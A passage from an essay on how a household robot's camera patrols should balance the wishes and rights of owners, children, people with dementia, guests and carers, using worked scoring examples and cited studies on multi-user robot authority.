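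The models received everyone's messages through a single "user" channel, each labelled with its sender. A home robot would also have to recognise voices, which adds another source of error. Yang and colleagues tested only whether models follow a given ranking, and they do not recommend a fixed hierarchy for real use. They say authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest a decision.

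Without such rules, a robot will follow its model's default tendencies. Han and colleagues recorded whether each person in their generated scenes would support or oppose each action, which is the information a rule for combining preferences needs. But they scored the models on values, not on whose wishes prevailed. The models also tended to overlook privacy, which could easily lead a robot to put the camera in the teenager's bedroom.

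### Children and people with dementia

A person's preferences can count even if she has no authority over the robot. A four-year-old shouldn't control the robot's patrol, but if it frightens her by rolling past her bed, that is as good a reason to keep it out of her room as an adult's dislike of it would be. She can't score three settings from 0 to 10, so somebody has to speak for her.

Anyone who fills in scores for another person gains a second vote. Suppose the mother develops dementia and the owner fills in her scores, giving 10 to the "all rooms" setting and 0 to the other two. The total for "all rooms" is then 20. Even if the teenager exaggerates and gives 10 to "common rooms", the total for that setting reaches only 16. The owner therefore controls the result, although the rule was meant to count three people equally.

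The owner may have the mother's interests at heart, as a parent who speaks for a baby usually does. The risk is greatest when the speaker benefits from the answer, as the owner does here because the patrol lets her sleep. Another relative could speak for the mother instead, and the family could check the answers against how the mother behaves, for example whether she sleeps badly on patrol nights. A caregiver's expertise does not remove the problem. Civit and colleagues note that giving a caregiver's health arguments more weight could improve decisions but reduce the care recipient's autonomy.

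A person with dementia may also have present wishes that conflict with her past ones. Suppose that, while she was well, the mother said she never wanted a camera in her bedroom. Now she smiles when the robot comes in and asks it to stay. When she refused the camera, she understood what recordings are and who might watch them, and she may not understand that now. But she enjoys the robot's company, and it would be cruel to send it away because of a statement she no longer remembers. Often the robot can stay with its camera off, which respects both wishes. If the camera is the only way to detect a fall, her family has to decide whether her past or present wishes should take priority, and no amount of data about her can settle that question.

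Teenagers need more say as they get older. Parents may reasonably decide whether a robot enters a six-year-old's bedroom at night, but that is much harder to justify for a sixteen-year-old. A robot that starts with the same settings for every child should at least prompt the family to review them each year, since parents have little reason to remember.

### Guests, carers and neighbours

The patrol table does not include the guest in the spare room. Suppose she scores all rooms 0, common rooms 6 and no patrol 9. With her scores added, the totals are 19 for all rooms, 24 for common rooms and 21 for no patrol, so common rooms wins. Without her scores, the winner is all rooms, the setting she likes least.

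Guests should not get an equal vote on everything. If ten guests with the same scores stayed for a wedding, the no-patrol option would win by 102 to 78, and the robot would not find the mother if she fell on the landing. It would be better to give each guest the right to keep the camera out of the room where they sleep, but no say over the rest of the house.

Asking visitors for consent when they arrive is a weak safeguard. A friend who objects to the robot can decline the invitation, though she might put up with the camera to avoid offending her host. A visiting carer can't leave without losing a day's pay, and perhaps the job. If the owner watches through the robot while the carer washes the owner's mother, the carer has agreed to this only because she needs the work. A neighbour whom the camera picks up through a window has not agreed to anything and may never know it happened.

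These people can't take part in family discussions or answer 20 sample cases, so the robot has to protect them by default, in ways that don't require learning their preferences first. It could keep its camera off in any room where a guest is sleeping, blur the view through the windows, and tell carers when someone is watching.

### The owner's authority and equal standing

There are good reasons to let the owner decide. She paid for the robot and may be liable for what it does. A robot with one person in charge is predictable, and nobody has a reason to exaggerate their preferences to influence it. It can also act quickly, for example to move a hot pan, because it doesn't have to consult everyone first. People seem to find this arrangement natural, as most of the robot designs in Abbo and Belpaeme's focus groups put an owner or administrator in charge. And if everyone's wishes counted equally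 for everything, a teenager could keep an expensive robot busy with errands all afternoon.

These arguments give the owner authority over the robot's time and work, but much less over the people it watches. Owning a camera, or a robot that carries one, does not normally entitle someone to film another adult in bed.

Equal standing is appealing partly because people notice when a robot takes sides. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports that when a robot unfairly supported some members of a group, it affected how people saw the group and how much they trusted the robot. In a family, a robot that always sides with one person could make existing quarrels worse.

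But giving everyone's preferences equal weight in a sum does not protect people who are outnumbered. The teenager's preferences count as much as the owner's, yet the camera still goes in the teenager's bedroom. Giving each person equal rights would protect the teenager better than giving each an equal vote. It therefore seems most defensible to let the owner decide how the robot spends its time, and to let each person who can understand the choice decide whether it may film them in their own room, touch them or open their belongings. Shared matters, such as patrols of the kitchen, can be settled by compromise or a vote.

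People should be able to waive these rights, since the teenager may want the robot to come in and wake them for an exam. But allowing waivers also exposes people to pressure. An owner who threatens to take away the teenager's phone can probably get permission for the camera, and the robot will record it as consent. The robot could ask the teenager again in private and let them withdraw permission without telling the owner why, but the owner will still notice that the robot no longer enters the room.

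Individual rights are least useful when two people have an equal claim to the same space. Suppose the mother and the teenager share a bedroom. The mother wants the camera there because she often falls at night, but the teenager doesn't. A sensor that detects falls without taking pictures might satisfy both. Without one, giving either person the right to bar the camera could leave the mother on the floor until morning, while giving either the right to admit it would leave the teenager with no privacy. Somebody then has to compare the two losses, and in most families that will be the owner.
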